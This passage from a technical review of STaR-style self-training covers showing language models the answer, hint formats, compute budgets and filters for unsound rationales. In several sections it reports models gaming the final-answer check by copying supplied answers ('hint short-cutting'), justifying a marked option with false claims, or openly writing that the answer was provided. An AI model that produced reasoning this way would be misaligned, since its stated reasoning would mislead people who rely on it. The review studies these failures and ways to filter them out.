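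The tasks also differ in how much luck can help. A model guessing on a five-option question will almost always be right at least once in 32 attempts, whereas a wrong derivation seldom ends in the right number and a wrong program seldom passes its tests. More attempts are therefore safer in competition mathematics and programming than on CommonsenseQA. Luck is a weaker explanation for STaR's trouble with addition. Perhaps GPT-J could give the sum of two single digits whatever its scratchpad contained, but Zelikman and colleagues do not report which sums went wrong.

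Finally, the number of attempts differed greatly. With 64 attempts per problem, a model will solve many of the moderately hard ones without being given the answer. The problems left over are the hardest, and on these a model given the answer is most likely to make up steps that lead to it. STaR gave the answer after one greedy attempt, so its failures must have included easier problems, for which GPT-J could more plausibly write a sound rationale, though this too is an inference.

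### Direct comparisons

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, compared the options on the same problems. They used four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they had first fine-tuned on worked solutions to mathematics problems. In each round, a model made eight forward attempts per problem. For problems it solved less than half the time, the model then either stopped, made up to 64 or 128 forward attempts, or made up to eight more attempts with the answer in the prompt. The table averages the results over the four models.

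| Treatment of the harder problems | Total attempts | Training problems solved | Accuracy on the three training datasets' tests | Accuracy on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further attempts | 0.24 million | 65.7% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| Up to 64 forward attempts | 0.87 million | 84.4% | 36.0% | 35.7% |
| Up to 128 forward attempts | 1.28 million | 86.7% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| Answer shown | 0.33 million | 98.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% |

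Showing the model the answer matched 64 forward attempts on the first set of tests and scored about a point higher on the second, with roughly a seventh of the additional sampling. That one-point difference is well within the noise. For example, when Ding and colleagues raised the limit from 64 attempts to 128, one model's MATH score fell from 33.1% to 25.8%. The savings in computation are much clearer than any difference in accuracy.

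The average also hides a difference between datasets that may come from lucky guesses. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, showing the answer beat 64 attempts by 2.9 points on average. On GSM8K and MATH, where the model has to produce the answer, it did worse by 1.8 points and about 1 point respectively. However, AQuA has only 254 test questions, and the three datasets outside the training data did not show the same pattern.

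Koh and colleagues provide a second comparison as a by-product of testing AdaSTaR. In one of their baselines, the model made one forward attempt at each problem and was shown the answer if it failed. In another, it made five forward attempts at each problem and was never shown the answer. Both baselines continued training the same model from round to round and used all the correct rationales.

| Dataset | Form of the answer | Chance that five random guesses include the right one | Answer shown after one failure | Five forward attempts |
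|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder (causal reasoning) | Yes or no | 97% | 94.2% | 80.0% |
| ANLI (inference from text) | Three labels | 87% | 64.6% | 58.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Usually four options | 76% | 71.8% | 71.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Five options | 67% | 76.0% | 73.0% |

Showing the model the answer did better than giving it more attempts on all four datasets, and took less computation. The gap was largest on the two datasets where guessing is easiest, as one would expect if extra attempts mostly added lucky guesses. On GSM8K and SVAMP, where Koh and colleagues had switched rationalisation off, five forward attempts beat two by 2.4 points and 1 point respectively.

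Another pair of their baselines weakens this pattern. When each round restarted from the original model, a version of ReST-EM with 11 forward attempts came within a point of the equivalent loop with rationalisation on three of the four datasets, and beat it by 5.4 points on ANLI. Scores on CLadder ranged from about 53% to 96% between methods, so the 14-point gap there may owe more to whether a particular run improved sharply than to the method used. All the results come from a single random seed.

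### Spending attempts according to difficulty

AdaSTaR changes which problems the model attempts, and the trainer still chooses whether to show the model the answer. Koh and colleagues had found that over ten rounds on ARC-Challenge, ordinary STaR trained on some easy problems 10 to 13 times and on some hard ones only once or twice. AdaSTaR records when the model last attempted each problem and how often it succeeded then. In each round, the model starts with the problems it attempted least recently, with ties going to those with the lowest success rate, and stops once it has produced enough correct rationales.

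On its own, this rule would give a weak model too many problems that it cannot solve properly. AdaSTaR therefore updates the records of only a fraction $\alpha^2$ of the problems it has just attempted, where $\alpha$ is the model's accuracy during training. At 50% accuracy, three-quarters of the problems keep their old records, so AdaSTaR soon selects them again, including many easy ones. This repetition decreases as the model improves.

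AdaSTaR had the best or joint best accuracy on all six datasets, and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate baseline. Without the $\alpha^2$ rule, its average accuracy fell from 77.8% to 68.3%. Most of that fall came from CLadder, but accuracy on the other five datasets still fell by 2.7 points on average. Favouring hard problems seems to work only if the model also keeps training on easier ones.

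*HS-STaR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drops the hardest problems. The model makes three forward attempts at each problem, and a separate reward model scores the steps. A problem counts as too easy if all three answers are correct and the reasoning scores well, and as too hard if all three are wrong and the reasoning scores badly. The rest are boundary problems. The overall budget averages eight attempts per problem, which leaves five per problem after the first three, and all of these go to the boundary problems. If half the dataset consists of boundary problems, each gets ten more attempts.

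Xiong and colleagues then varied which problems received the extra attempts. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds.

| Use of the remaining attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all problems | 45.7% |
| Too-easy problems only | 44.2% |
| Too-hard problems only | 42.2% |
| Boundary and too-hard problems | 46.0% |
| Boundary problems only | 47.5% |

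Resampling the hardest problems was the worst use of the budget, but this does not prove that they are useless for training. Xiong and colleagues train on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, so a problem the model never solves produces no training data, however many attempts it gets. Concentrating on the hardest problems also left the boundary problems with only three attempts each.

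Another experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that hard problems are useful when a good solution is available. They added a reference solution from the dataset for every GSM8K problem that the model had failed in all its attempts. Accuracy rose for all four models, whether they had made few attempts or many. The difficulty with the hardest problems is therefore getting a sound solution, and a hint helps only if the model can write one once it knows the answer. Qwen3-8B apparently could not do this reliably, since adding hinted rationales for the problems it had failed lowered its MATH-500 score by 4.0 points.

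### Which successors kept rationalisation

Summaries in later papers are an unreliable guide to which methods use rationalisation. Lee and colleagues write that it recurs in methods like ReST and cite *Beyond Human Data* as an example, but that paper's own comparison table marks ReST-EM as not using it. Koh and colleagues treat STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as the same method, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning never shows the model the answer. Unless it names another source, the table below follows each method's own paper.

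| Method | Rationalisation | Treatment of a failed problem |
|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM (2023) | Dropped | Samples 32 or 64 solutions and drops the problem if all are wrong |
| TRICE (2023) | Changed | Can start from a hinted rationale, which the first correct forward attempt replaces |
| *V-STaR* (2024) | Apparently dropped | Trains the generator on the original solutions and correct generated ones; Koh and colleagues list it among methods without rationalisation |
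| Guided Self-Improvement (Ding and colleagues, 2024) | Changed | Gives the answer or another form of help on any problem solved less than half the time |
| AdaSTaR (2025) | Kept for four datasets, dropped for two in mathematics | Shows the answer after a failed forward attempt where rationalisation is on |
| HS-STaR (2025) | Dropped | Gives boundary problems more forward attempts and the hardest ones none |

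Koh and colleagues also list Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, B-STaR and Lean-STaR as methods that take more samples and do without rationalisation.

### A decision procedure

These steps assume that a program can check the answers and that the trainer can run about eight attempts per problem. The cut-off points are approximate.

1. **Make several forward attempts before showing any answer.** Eight is a common budget, and Xiong and colleagues sorted problems usefully with three. Waiting for more than one failure follows from the cost calculation; nobody has tested it separately. With a model as weak as GPT-J, STaR's experience is a reason to keep the temperature low.
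2. **Stop sampling problems that the model almost always solves.** Keep a few correct rationales for each. Experiments support this directly, since extra attempts at easy problems lowered accuracy in HS-STaR.
3. **Spend spare attempts on problems that the model sometimes solves,** roughly between one time in eight and seven in eight. HS-STaR provides direct evidence for this, but only in mathematics and with training on pairs of responses.
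4. **If the answer is one of a few options, treat a success rate near chance as failure.** Show the answer instead of sampling again. The arithmetic of guessing supports this, and so does one pair of Koh and colleagues' baselines, while the other pair does not.
5. **If the model has to produce the answer and already does well on such tasks, do not show it.** Try the failed problems again after the next round of training, with 32 or more attempts if the budget allows, and drop the rest. The evidence is ReST-EM's results over several rounds and the loss that Lee and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B.
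6. **If the model is weak at the task and attempts are scarce, show the answer.** Ding and colleagues found that this worked about as well as 64 attempts, for far less computation. No experiment has established how strong a model must be before the hint starts to do harm.
7. **Train once with the hinted rationales and once without them, and compare the two models on problems held out from training.** The published results point in both directions, so a trainer cannot safely assume the sign of the effect for a new model or task.

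## How to show the answer and what to ask for

A trainer who shows the answer must also choose how much to reveal and what to ask for. In Lee and colleagues' tests, changing only the instruction removed most of the harm. The hint matters too, because it determines what the model can copy and what it still has to work out.

The table illustrates the main forms of hint with five examples for the GSM8K problem about Josh's house, each with a rationale that a model might write. Josh buys the house for \$80,000 and spends \$50,000 on repairs, which add 150% of the purchase price, or \$120,000, to its value. The house is now worth \$200,000 and Josh has spent \$130,000, so his profit is \$70,000. The wording of the examples and the multiple-choice version of the problem are invented.

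| Form of hint | Text added to the prompt | Possible rationale | What the model can copy | What it must still derive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option marked | "(CORRECT)" after option (b), \$70,000 | The repairs raised the value a lot, so Josh made a profit. \$70,000 is the most sensible option. | The answer | A reason for choosing it |
| Answer before the working | "Answer: \$70,000. Working:" | Josh spent \$130,000. With a profit of \$70,000, the house must be worth \$200,000. So he made \$70,000. | The answer, and any step it can get by working backwards | A route from the question to the answer |
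| Full reference solution | The whole calculation above | The value rises by \$120,000 to \$200,000. Subtracting \$130,000 leaves \$70,000. | Everything | Nothing |
| Part of a solution | "The repairs add \$120,000 to the value." | So the house is worth \$200,000. Josh spent \$130,000 and made \$70,000. | The first step | The other steps and the answer |
| Clue without the answer | "The 150% is an increase on the purchase price." | 150% of \$80,000 is \$120,000, so the house is worth \$200,000. Josh spent \$130,000 and made \$70,000. | How to read the question | Every calculation and the answer |

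With the first three hints, the model can pass the final-answer check by copying. The second rationale sounds like a calculation, although it never uses the 150%. The last two prompts leave the answer out, so a correct answer is again some evidence that the reasoning worked. The model can still fail with these prompts, though, and the trainer may need several attempts to get a usable rationale.

### Showing only the final answer

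Marking an option takes the least effort, but it can make the reasoning worse. *See, Think, Learn* (Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna, 2025) applied STaR to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. In one question, the model had to choose which of two pictured animals, a lizard or a polar bear, has camouflage for a sandy desert. Without a hint, it wrote that the lizard suits the desert and the polar bear suits snow, but chose the wrong picture. With the right picture marked as correct, it chose that picture but wrote that the polar bear has camouflage for a sandy desert.

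The model had probably mixed up the two figures. The hint corrected its choice but not the mix-up, so it justified the marked option with a false claim about polar bears. Of the two rationales, only the one with the false claim passes the final-answer check.

Putting the answer before the working can be safer if the working has a fixed format. In Zelikman and colleagues' addition task, the model can copy the digits of the sum, but each line of the scratchpad still has to fit the digits being added. This leaves the model little room to invent an argument, which it could do in a free-form explanation.

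Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, used free explanations in reinforcement learning. They gave a model the question and the final answer, asked for the reasoning, and used the resulting explanation in two ways. The first adds a term to GRPO that makes the explanation more probable given the question alone, so the model learns something even when all its forward attempts fail. The second uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, to make the explanation (the preferred response) more probable relative to a forward attempt (the rejected one).

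The gains were largest on hard problems. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found the correct answer to MATH test problems within four attempts.

| Training | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 91% | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO with expert-written solutions | 95% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO with the model's own explanations | 96% | 76% | 23% |

With DPO, training on the model's own explanations gave better results than training on expert solutions in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B on MATH, which scored 53.6% with expert solutions and 50.2% with regularly refreshed explanations. Zhou, Li and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the expert text being so improbable for the model. DPO's objective can be met by making such text slightly more probable, even if the model remains very unlikely to write it.

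They also argue that an explanation is, on average, at least as likely to lead to the correct answer as a forward attempt's reasoning. Let $s(c)$ be the probability that the model answers correctly after writing the reasoning $c$. The posterior weights each $c$ by its unaided probability times $s(c)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{posterior}}[s(c)]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s(c)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[s(c)]}\geq\mathbb{E}[s(c)],$$

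where the averages without a subscript are over unaided reasoning. The inequality holds because the variance of $s(c)$ cannot be negative. But it applies to samples from the posterior, and a model with the answer in its prompt generally samples from something else. The polar bear rationale would hardly lead an unaided reader to the right figure. As practical evidence, the paper reports that GPT-4o usually found more correct steps in the explanations than in the forward attempts.

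The experiment compares the model's own text with someone else's, but does not compare explanations with correct forward attempts at the same problems. In Lee and colleagues' tests, answer-conditioned text did worse than such attempts. The model was also weak at level 5, so it had much room to improve there.

### How a model learns to trust the hint

Because STaR never trains on hinted prompts, the model learns what to do with a hint only from the demonstrations that precede the question. When Zelikman and colleagues left the demonstrations out after the first round, the model gradually got worse at rationalisation over long training runs.

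Keeping some hinted prompts in the training data, to preserve the model's ability to write rationales from a supplied answer, led to a problem called hint short-cutting. The final-answer check had kept only rationales that ended in the marked answer, so the marked answer always matched the final answer in these records. The model learned to copy the marked answer because that was easier than following the argument.

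One example is a question about Billy, who bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the dataset counts "train station" as correct. The model wrote that Billy must be somewhere he could wait for his wife and that people can wait for flights at an airport, but then concluded that the answer was "train station".

The argument for the airport is reasonable, and Zelikman and colleagues call the dataset's answer surprising, but the rationale's conclusion is unrelated to its argument. The rationale still passes the final-answer check, and a record of it without the mark would train the model to argue for one option and choose another. The hinted model that calculated a loss for Josh and then gave his correct profit showed the same mismatch, and it had also trained with the answer in its prompt.

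The model may therefore forget how to rationalise if its training data leaves out hinted prompts, but including them may make it stop connecting its reasoning to its answer. The paper gives no figures for either effect. Keeping the demonstrations in the prompt avoids having to choose, but it makes the prompts longer and keeps the rationales closer to the style of the original examples. The original model could instead write all the hinted rationales, though the paper does not test this. Because that model never trains on hints, it cannot learn the shortcut, but it also never gets better at the task.

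### Whole solutions, single steps and half a rationale

A full solution leaves the model nothing to derive, and Kim and colleagues' model mostly condensed the solutions it was given. In *Lean-STaR*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead revealed a known solution one step at a time.

Lin and colleagues worked with Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Existing proofs contain the tactics but not the thinking behind them, and even GPT-4 was poor at supplying that thinking from a few demonstrations. So Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4 the current state of a proof and the tactic a person had used next, and asked for the thought that came before the tactic. They designed the prompt to discourage thoughts that sound like hindsight.

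This produced 52,438 thoughts from 17,256 proofs. In the training records, the tactic moves from the prompt to the end of the response. The student, a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, receives only the proof state and has to generate both the thought and the tactic.

| Training | miniF2F problems proved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Tactics only | 29.5% |
| Tactics only, then one round on its own successful proofs | 30.7% |
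| Thoughts and tactics | 32.8% |
| Thoughts and tactics, then one round on its own successful proofs | 34.0% |
| The same, after a second round | 34.8% |

The thoughts added 3.3 points on miniF2F, or eight of its 244 competition problems, and 5.0 points on 320 theorems from Lean's own library, or 16 theorems. Self-training alone added only 1.2 points on miniF2F, so it does not account for the whole improvement. However, no version trained on thoughts that GPT-4 had written without seeing the tactic, so the results do not show whether showing it the tactic helped.

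Lean-STaR has an advantage over most uses of rationalisation because Lean checks every tactic at test time, though it does not check the thoughts. In one of the paper's examples, the thought contains a wrong calculation, but the proof still succeeds because Lean does the calculation itself. A model that solves word problems in plain text would have carried the error into its answer.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, treat the hint in the opposite way. Their method keeps the hint in the training prompt and never trains the student to write the reasoning. The main task is to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, and the hint is half of a rationale by a larger teacher model, which ends in "true" or "false":

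1. Software splits the teacher's rationale in half by number of sentences.
2. It deletes every sentence in the first half that states a verdict, and puts the rest in the student's prompt.
3. The second half goes at the start of the student's response, followed by the verdict.
4. Training makes only the verdict more probable. The student reads the teacher's reasoning but does not learn to reproduce it.
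5. At test time there is no teacher text, and the student writes its own reasoning before its verdict.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on BRIGHT, a set of difficult search tasks from twelve domains. They used a ranking score that reaches 100 when the most relevant passages come first. Across four models, EKLAV scored 2.2 to 3.1 points higher than ordinary training, which uses the teacher's full rationale and verdict. The students' first verdicts also came later in their reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, the first verdict typically came 85% of the way through, compared with 37% after ordinary training.

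A third version of Qwen3-8B was also trained only on the verdict, but the whole teacher rationale stayed in the response. It scored 30.3, compared with 31.5 for ordinary training and 34.2 for EKLAV, which suggests that the hint in the prompt is important. But this version also kept the verdicts in the first half of the rationale, so EKLAV's higher score could come from moving the text into the prompt, deleting the verdicts, or both.

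The deletion is also incomplete. It leaves the second half of the teacher's rationale unfiltered, so the student can often read the verdict there just before giving its own. When the student began its second pass through the data, its training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the verdicts, fell about tenfold, while its loss on other examples barely changed. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memorised answers.

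EKLAV may work mainly by leaving the student's existing reasoning alone. The BRIGHT results don't include scores for the untrained students, but a related experiment on ranking tables does. On one of its datasets, ordinary training lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 89.6 to 88.1, while EKLAV raised it to 92.0. EKLAV did worse than ordinary training in mathematics, where a student may need to learn the reasoning steps. Its accuracy was lower in 23 of 29 exploratory comparisons, and 5.9 points lower on average across all 29.

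### Clues that leave the answer out

The model that failed the problem is the obvious candidate to write a clue. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested this with eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was given its wrong reasoning, its wrong answer and the correct answer, and was asked to write one to three sentences that would have helped it, without giving the answer away. For word problems, the instruction included suggestions to explain what the quantities mean, which operations to use and what the model had overlooked.

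Software rejected any hint that contained the answer, and after three rejections it masked the answer in the hint. The model then tried the problem again with the hint. Accuracy over all problems, including those the model had already solved, rose by an average of 4.4 points.

Much of that gain may come from the second try alone. When the models were told only that their previous answer was wrong, accuracy rose by an average of 2.45 points. The two averages cover different sets of models and tasks, so they can be compared only roughly. Telling a model that its answer was wrong also reveals the right one when there are only two options.

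Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. This could be because harder problems cause both long hints and failures, so Igitkhanian and Arakelyan read 100 examples of similar difficulty. Even among these, long hints were mostly noise, including repetition and invented continuations of the problem, while short, specific hints led to corrections.

The experiment suggests that a small model often cannot find its mistake even when it is given the right answer, so a rationale it writes towards that answer may avoid the step that went wrong. However, the experiment involved no training, and it used three-sentence clues rather than full rationales.

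*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (October 2026) gives the job to a stronger model. Its method, SPLICE, uses Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking to write the reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a tutor, which has a reference solution split into steps. The finished rationales then train a smaller student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When an attempt fails, the process is as follows:

1. The tutor finds the last paragraph that made progress, and the software deletes everything after it.
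2. The tutor writes a hint towards the first step that the attempt still lacks.
3. The tutor rewrites the hint in the style of the surrounding reasoning, and the software appends it.
4. The generator continues from there, and the tutor checks the new solution.

Hints have five levels. The first names the next goal, and the next three add a specific claim, then a method, then an outline of the whole correction. The fifth carries out the step on which the generator is stuck. The level rises when an attempt gets no further than before, and falls after progress. The generator therefore gets about as much help as it needs, whereas STaR always reveals the whole answer.

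In early runs, the generator often ended its reasoning immediately after a hint, or began the next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and went back to its own idea. To make it use the hints, the final method blocks such words and the end-of-reasoning marker for 200 tokens after each hint. Every hint also opens with a statement that the reasoning is unfinished.

The process produced 2,130 accepted rationales from 2,500 competition problems, and 1,362 of them contained at least one hint. The researchers then filtered the rationales in two stages, using records of how each was produced. The first stage removed 121 that the process had damaged, mostly by compressing long reasoning. The second removed 219 in which the tutor had reached the most explicit level of hint without any verified progress.

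After training on each version of the data, the student was tested on 90 AIME problems and 45 olympiad proofs. Other models graded the proofs from 0 to 7.

| Training data | Rationales | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proof attempts scoring 6 or more, out of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided attempts, right or wrong | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Correct unaided attempts | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
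| SPLICE, unfiltered | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE, after the first filter | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| SPLICE, after both filters | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

After the first filter, SPLICE beat unaided attempts by about four points on AIME, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 6.9. Without filtering, the gain was about one point and could have been due to chance. The first filter also produced more very good proofs, although the mean proof score fell slightly. The second filter hardly changed the scores, but it increased the number of proof attempts in which the student ended its reasoning unprompted from 820 to 927 out of 1,440.

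These gains include whatever the student learned from a stronger tutor. The hinted rationales also cover problems that the generator had failed to solve, so it is hard to separate the effect of better coverage from that of better reasoning.

Unlike STaR, SPLICE leaves the hints in the training records, written as if they were the generator's own thoughts, which is why its students write hints to themselves at test time. The hints made up less than 5% of the training text, but the untrained student assigned them such low probability that they accounted for a fifth to a quarter of its initial training loss. A trainer could keep the hints as context without training the student to write them, as EKLAV does with its teacher's reasoning. SPLICE lists this as a test not yet run.

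### Explaining why the other options are wrong

Sharma and colleagues first have the model describe an image, reason about it and answer a question without a hint. If the answer is correct, they use a second prompt to give the model the correct option and ask why a particular wrong option is wrong. A question with four options can yield three such explanations. They leave the correct answer out of the training record.

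With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method beat their version of STaR in three of four subject areas.

| Training | Common sense | Natural science | Language | Social science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 34.2% | 46.9% |
| STaR | 65.0% | 53.9% | 48.8% | 41.9% | 52.4% |
| See, Think, Learn | 67.2% | 50.5% | 55.9% | 43.8% | 54.3% |

The paper reports an average of 51.2% for STaR, but STaR's four scores average 52.4%, so the overall advantage over STaR is 1.9 points, not 3.1. Removing the explanations of wrong options lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on language tasks and 2.6 points on common-sense tasks. Those explanations also make the training set considerably larger, and the paper has no control with the same amount of text.

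The method drops every question the model answers wrongly, so it does not help with the problems that rationalisation was meant to solve. STaR's training data includes extra questions, which may explain its lead in natural science. Sharma and colleagues attribute that lead partly to shortcuts, but this is less likely because a shortcut that depends on the hint cannot help on a test without hints.

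The paper also tests ordinary rationalisation indirectly. A version trained only on correct forward attempts, without image descriptions, scored 59.6% on common sense and 46.4% on language. STaR, which adds rationalisations for the failures, scored 5.4 and 2.4 points higher.

A model asked why an option is wrong can still reveal the correct answer. When explaining why the polar bear was wrong in the question about desert camouflage, the model began by stating that the correct answer was (a). The student then learns to write that sentence as part of its explanation, although its prompt no longer says which option is correct.

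### The formats side by side

No study has tested all these formats on the same problems. The baselines in the table differ from row to row, so the effects can't be used to rank the formats.

| Form of hint | Instruction | Removed before training | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option marked (Zelikman and colleagues) | Write a rationale like the demonstrations | The mark | +3.7 points on CommonsenseQA over the loop without rationalisation |
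| Answer before the working (Zelikman and colleagues) | Fill in the scratchpad and repeat the sum | The answer | Two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round |
| Final answer (Zhou, Li and colleagues) | Explain how to reach it | The answer from the prompt | 23% on the hardest MATH problems within four attempts, against 2% for GRPO alone |
| Final answer (Lee and colleagues) | Argue towards it, or treat it more neutrally | The answer from the prompt | −16.2 points on MATH-500 when arguing towards it, −0.7 to −4.3 otherwise, against forward attempts |
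| Full solution (Kim and colleagues) | Solve the original question correctly | The solution | −25.4 points on MATH-500 against unaided responses |
| Next proof step (Lin and colleagues) | Write the thought that leads to it, without hindsight | The step from the prompt; it becomes the target | +3.3 points on miniF2F over training on tactics alone |
| Half a teacher's rationale (Singh and colleagues) | Judge whether the passage is relevant | Verdicts in the first half; the hint stays until test time | +2.2 to +3.1 points on BRIGHT, but −5.9 in mathematics, against training on full rationales |
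| Clues spliced into a failed attempt (*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*) | Continue from the clue | The failed reasoning; the clues stay | About +4 points on AIME after filtering, against unaided attempts |
| Clue without the answer (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan) | Write one to three helpful sentences, then try again | Nothing, as there was no training | +4.4 points, against +2.45 for a bare retry |
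| Correct option named (Sharma and colleagues) | Explain why another option is wrong | The correct option from the prompt | +1.9 points on average over STaR with LLaVA |

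## Checking rationales that were written with the answer in view

Whatever form the hint takes, a trainer has to decide which of the resulting rationales to keep. Checking the final answer filters out some bad reasoning when the model works without seeing the answer, but not when the model can copy the answer from the hint.

### How much a correct answer proves

Suppose a model can reason soundly about 30 of 100 hard problems with five options each, and that sound reasoning always leads to the correct option. On the other 70, it reasons badly and picks an option at random, so it gets 14 right. Its forward attempts therefore pass the final-answer check on 44 problems, and 14 of those 44 rationales (32%) are unsound.

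The prompt now includes the answers. If the model always ends with the answer it is given, and having that answer neither helps nor hinders its reasoning, all 100 rationales pass and 70% of them are unsound.

| Type of question | Forward attempts that pass | Unsound share of these | Hinted attempts that pass | Unsound share of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five options | 44 | 32% | 100 | 70% |
| Yes or no | 65 | 54% | 100 | 70% |
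| Open answer that guessing never finds | 30 | 0% | 100 | 70% |

A rationale passes the check if it ends in the correct answer. When the model can't see that answer and has five options, sound reasoning is five times as likely to pass as unsound reasoning that amounts to a random guess, so a pass is fairly good evidence of sound reasoning. On yes/no questions, sound reasoning is only twice as likely to pass. When the model can see the answer, both kinds of rationale always pass, so a pass is no evidence that the reasoning is sound.

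Guesses are often better than random. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple rules, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, answer about 30% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly without any reasoning. At that rate, 21 of the 70 bad attempts would pass, and 41% of the forward rationales that pass would be unsound.

STaR shows the answer only after a failure, which does not help in this example. The model cannot reason about any of the 56 problems it fails, so all 56 hinted rationales are unsound, and the combined training set is again 70% unsound. This assumption is pessimistic, since rationalisation is used because knowing the answer may help the model find a sound argument. If it helped with half of the failures, the unsound share would fall to 42%. But all 100 rationales would pass in either case, so the check cannot show whether the hint helped. Zelikman and colleagues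 warn that yes/no decisions produce many poor rationales, and they leave filtering them as an open problem.

### What gets through

The first four examples in the table come from the appendix to the STaR paper, which collects rationales that reach the correct answer by bad reasoning. The last is the kind of output Khanna and colleagues got when they first tried rationalisation on security alerts.

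| Failure | Task | Rationale, slightly reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the question | What might someone get from learning about science? | The answer must be something people get from learning about science. Learning about science increases knowledge. So the answer is increased knowledge. |
| Assuming the conclusion | A singer's foot caught on a wire and he had a small what? | The answer must be something that would make the singer stumble. His foot caught on a wire, so he would stumble. So the answer is stumble. |
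| Giving no reason | Where can one gain knowledge, other than from school or text? | The answer must be a place to gain knowledge other than school or text. The answer is meeting. |
| Irrelevant truth | A squirrel ran up to its home. Where is the small dog barking? | The answer must be a place where a small dog would bark. Squirrels are not small dogs. So the answer is tree. |
| Open mention of the supplied answer | Is this security alert malicious or benign? | The answer is provided, so the correct answer is malicious. |

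Zelikman and colleagues describe restating the question as a key failure, assuming the conclusion as less common, and giving no reason as rare, but they do not count any of these or separate forward attempts from hinted ones. The demonstrations may partly cause these failures, since all seven in the appendix begin with what the answer "must" or "should" be. A model can copy that opening without supplying the fact that ought to follow it.

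Some of these failures are worse as training data than others. The rationale about science contains nothing false, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that such text may help the model even though it explains little to a reader. The rationale about squirrels is worse because it teaches the model to put "so" between unrelated statements.

### Checks beyond the final answer

Trainers can add other checks, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

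| Check | What it requires | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | A list of phrases | Open mentions of the supplied answer | Unstated reliance on the answer |
| Position of the answer | A text search | Answers that come before any working | Bad arguments with a late answer; it also flags quick, sound solutions |
| Model judge | A call to a capable model for each rationale | Missing reasons, circular arguments and many false steps | Errors that the judge shares, and well-hidden reliance on the answer |
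| Entropy-based filter | Token probabilities from a model | Sudden jumps to the answer | A gradual drift towards it |
| Re-solving | A second model, run with and without the rationale | Rationales that contribute nothing, and pasted answers | False arguments that point to the right answer |

### Searching for phrases and early answers

*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) describes a phrase filter for rationales that a model wrote from a known label. The researchers first removed overlong rationales and those whose final verdict contradicted the label. They then searched for wording such as "aligns with the given label", and human annotators deleted or rewrote those passages. Only about 50 of 10,000 rationales needed such edits. That count includes only rationales that mentioned the label in such wording, and the model may have relied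 on the label far more often.

Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPIN*, applied a similar filter to reasoning about images for robots. Their generator had the question, the correct answer and the positions of the relevant objects. Software discarded any rationale with a phrase such as "based on the provided answer". Huang and colleagues say this keeps the reasoning independent, but it removes only rationales that openly refer to the supplied answer.

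The software also discarded rationales containing hesitations such as "wait", which Huang and colleagues took as a sign that the model had used the wrong objects. This filter is risky in other subjects. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that the most harmful hinted responses had lost nearly all such words.

Searching for the first mention of the answer catches rationales that begin with their conclusion. But based on Lee and colleagues' answer-first rates, this search would flag hinted rationales only 1.8 times as often as forward ones, and removing everything flagged would discard more than a quarter of the forward rationales. The late-answer rationales it leaves in also do some harm.

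The search also needs an answer that is easy to recognise. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) located the answers to AIME problems by searching for a number, but needed a language model to find where a rationale gave away the answer to a multiple-choice question or logic puzzle. Searching for a number can also produce a false match, because the same number may appear earlier as an unrelated intermediate value.

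### Model judges and the CrowdStrike classifier

Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, published their alert classifier in July 2026. After seeing rationales that simply said the answer had been provided, they wrote a stricter prompt and added a judge.

The new prompt tells the model to examine the command that triggered the alert, the programs that launched it, the action the security software took and how common the file is. The analysis must cite specific values and not mention that the model knew the classification. The original model writes three analyses for each alert that the classifier got wrong. A larger model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, then scores each analysis from 1 to 5, and those that score 3 or more are kept.

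| Score | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mentions being told the answer, opens with remarks such as "We need to", cites no specific values, consists only of a label, or breaks off |
| 2 | Mentions some of the evidence without examining it in depth |
| 3 | Examines several pieces of evidence with specific values; minor faults allowed |
| 4 | Examines the command, the programs that launched it, the security software's action and the file's prevalence, with specific values |
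| 5 | Examines the evidence systematically and reaches a well-supported conclusion |

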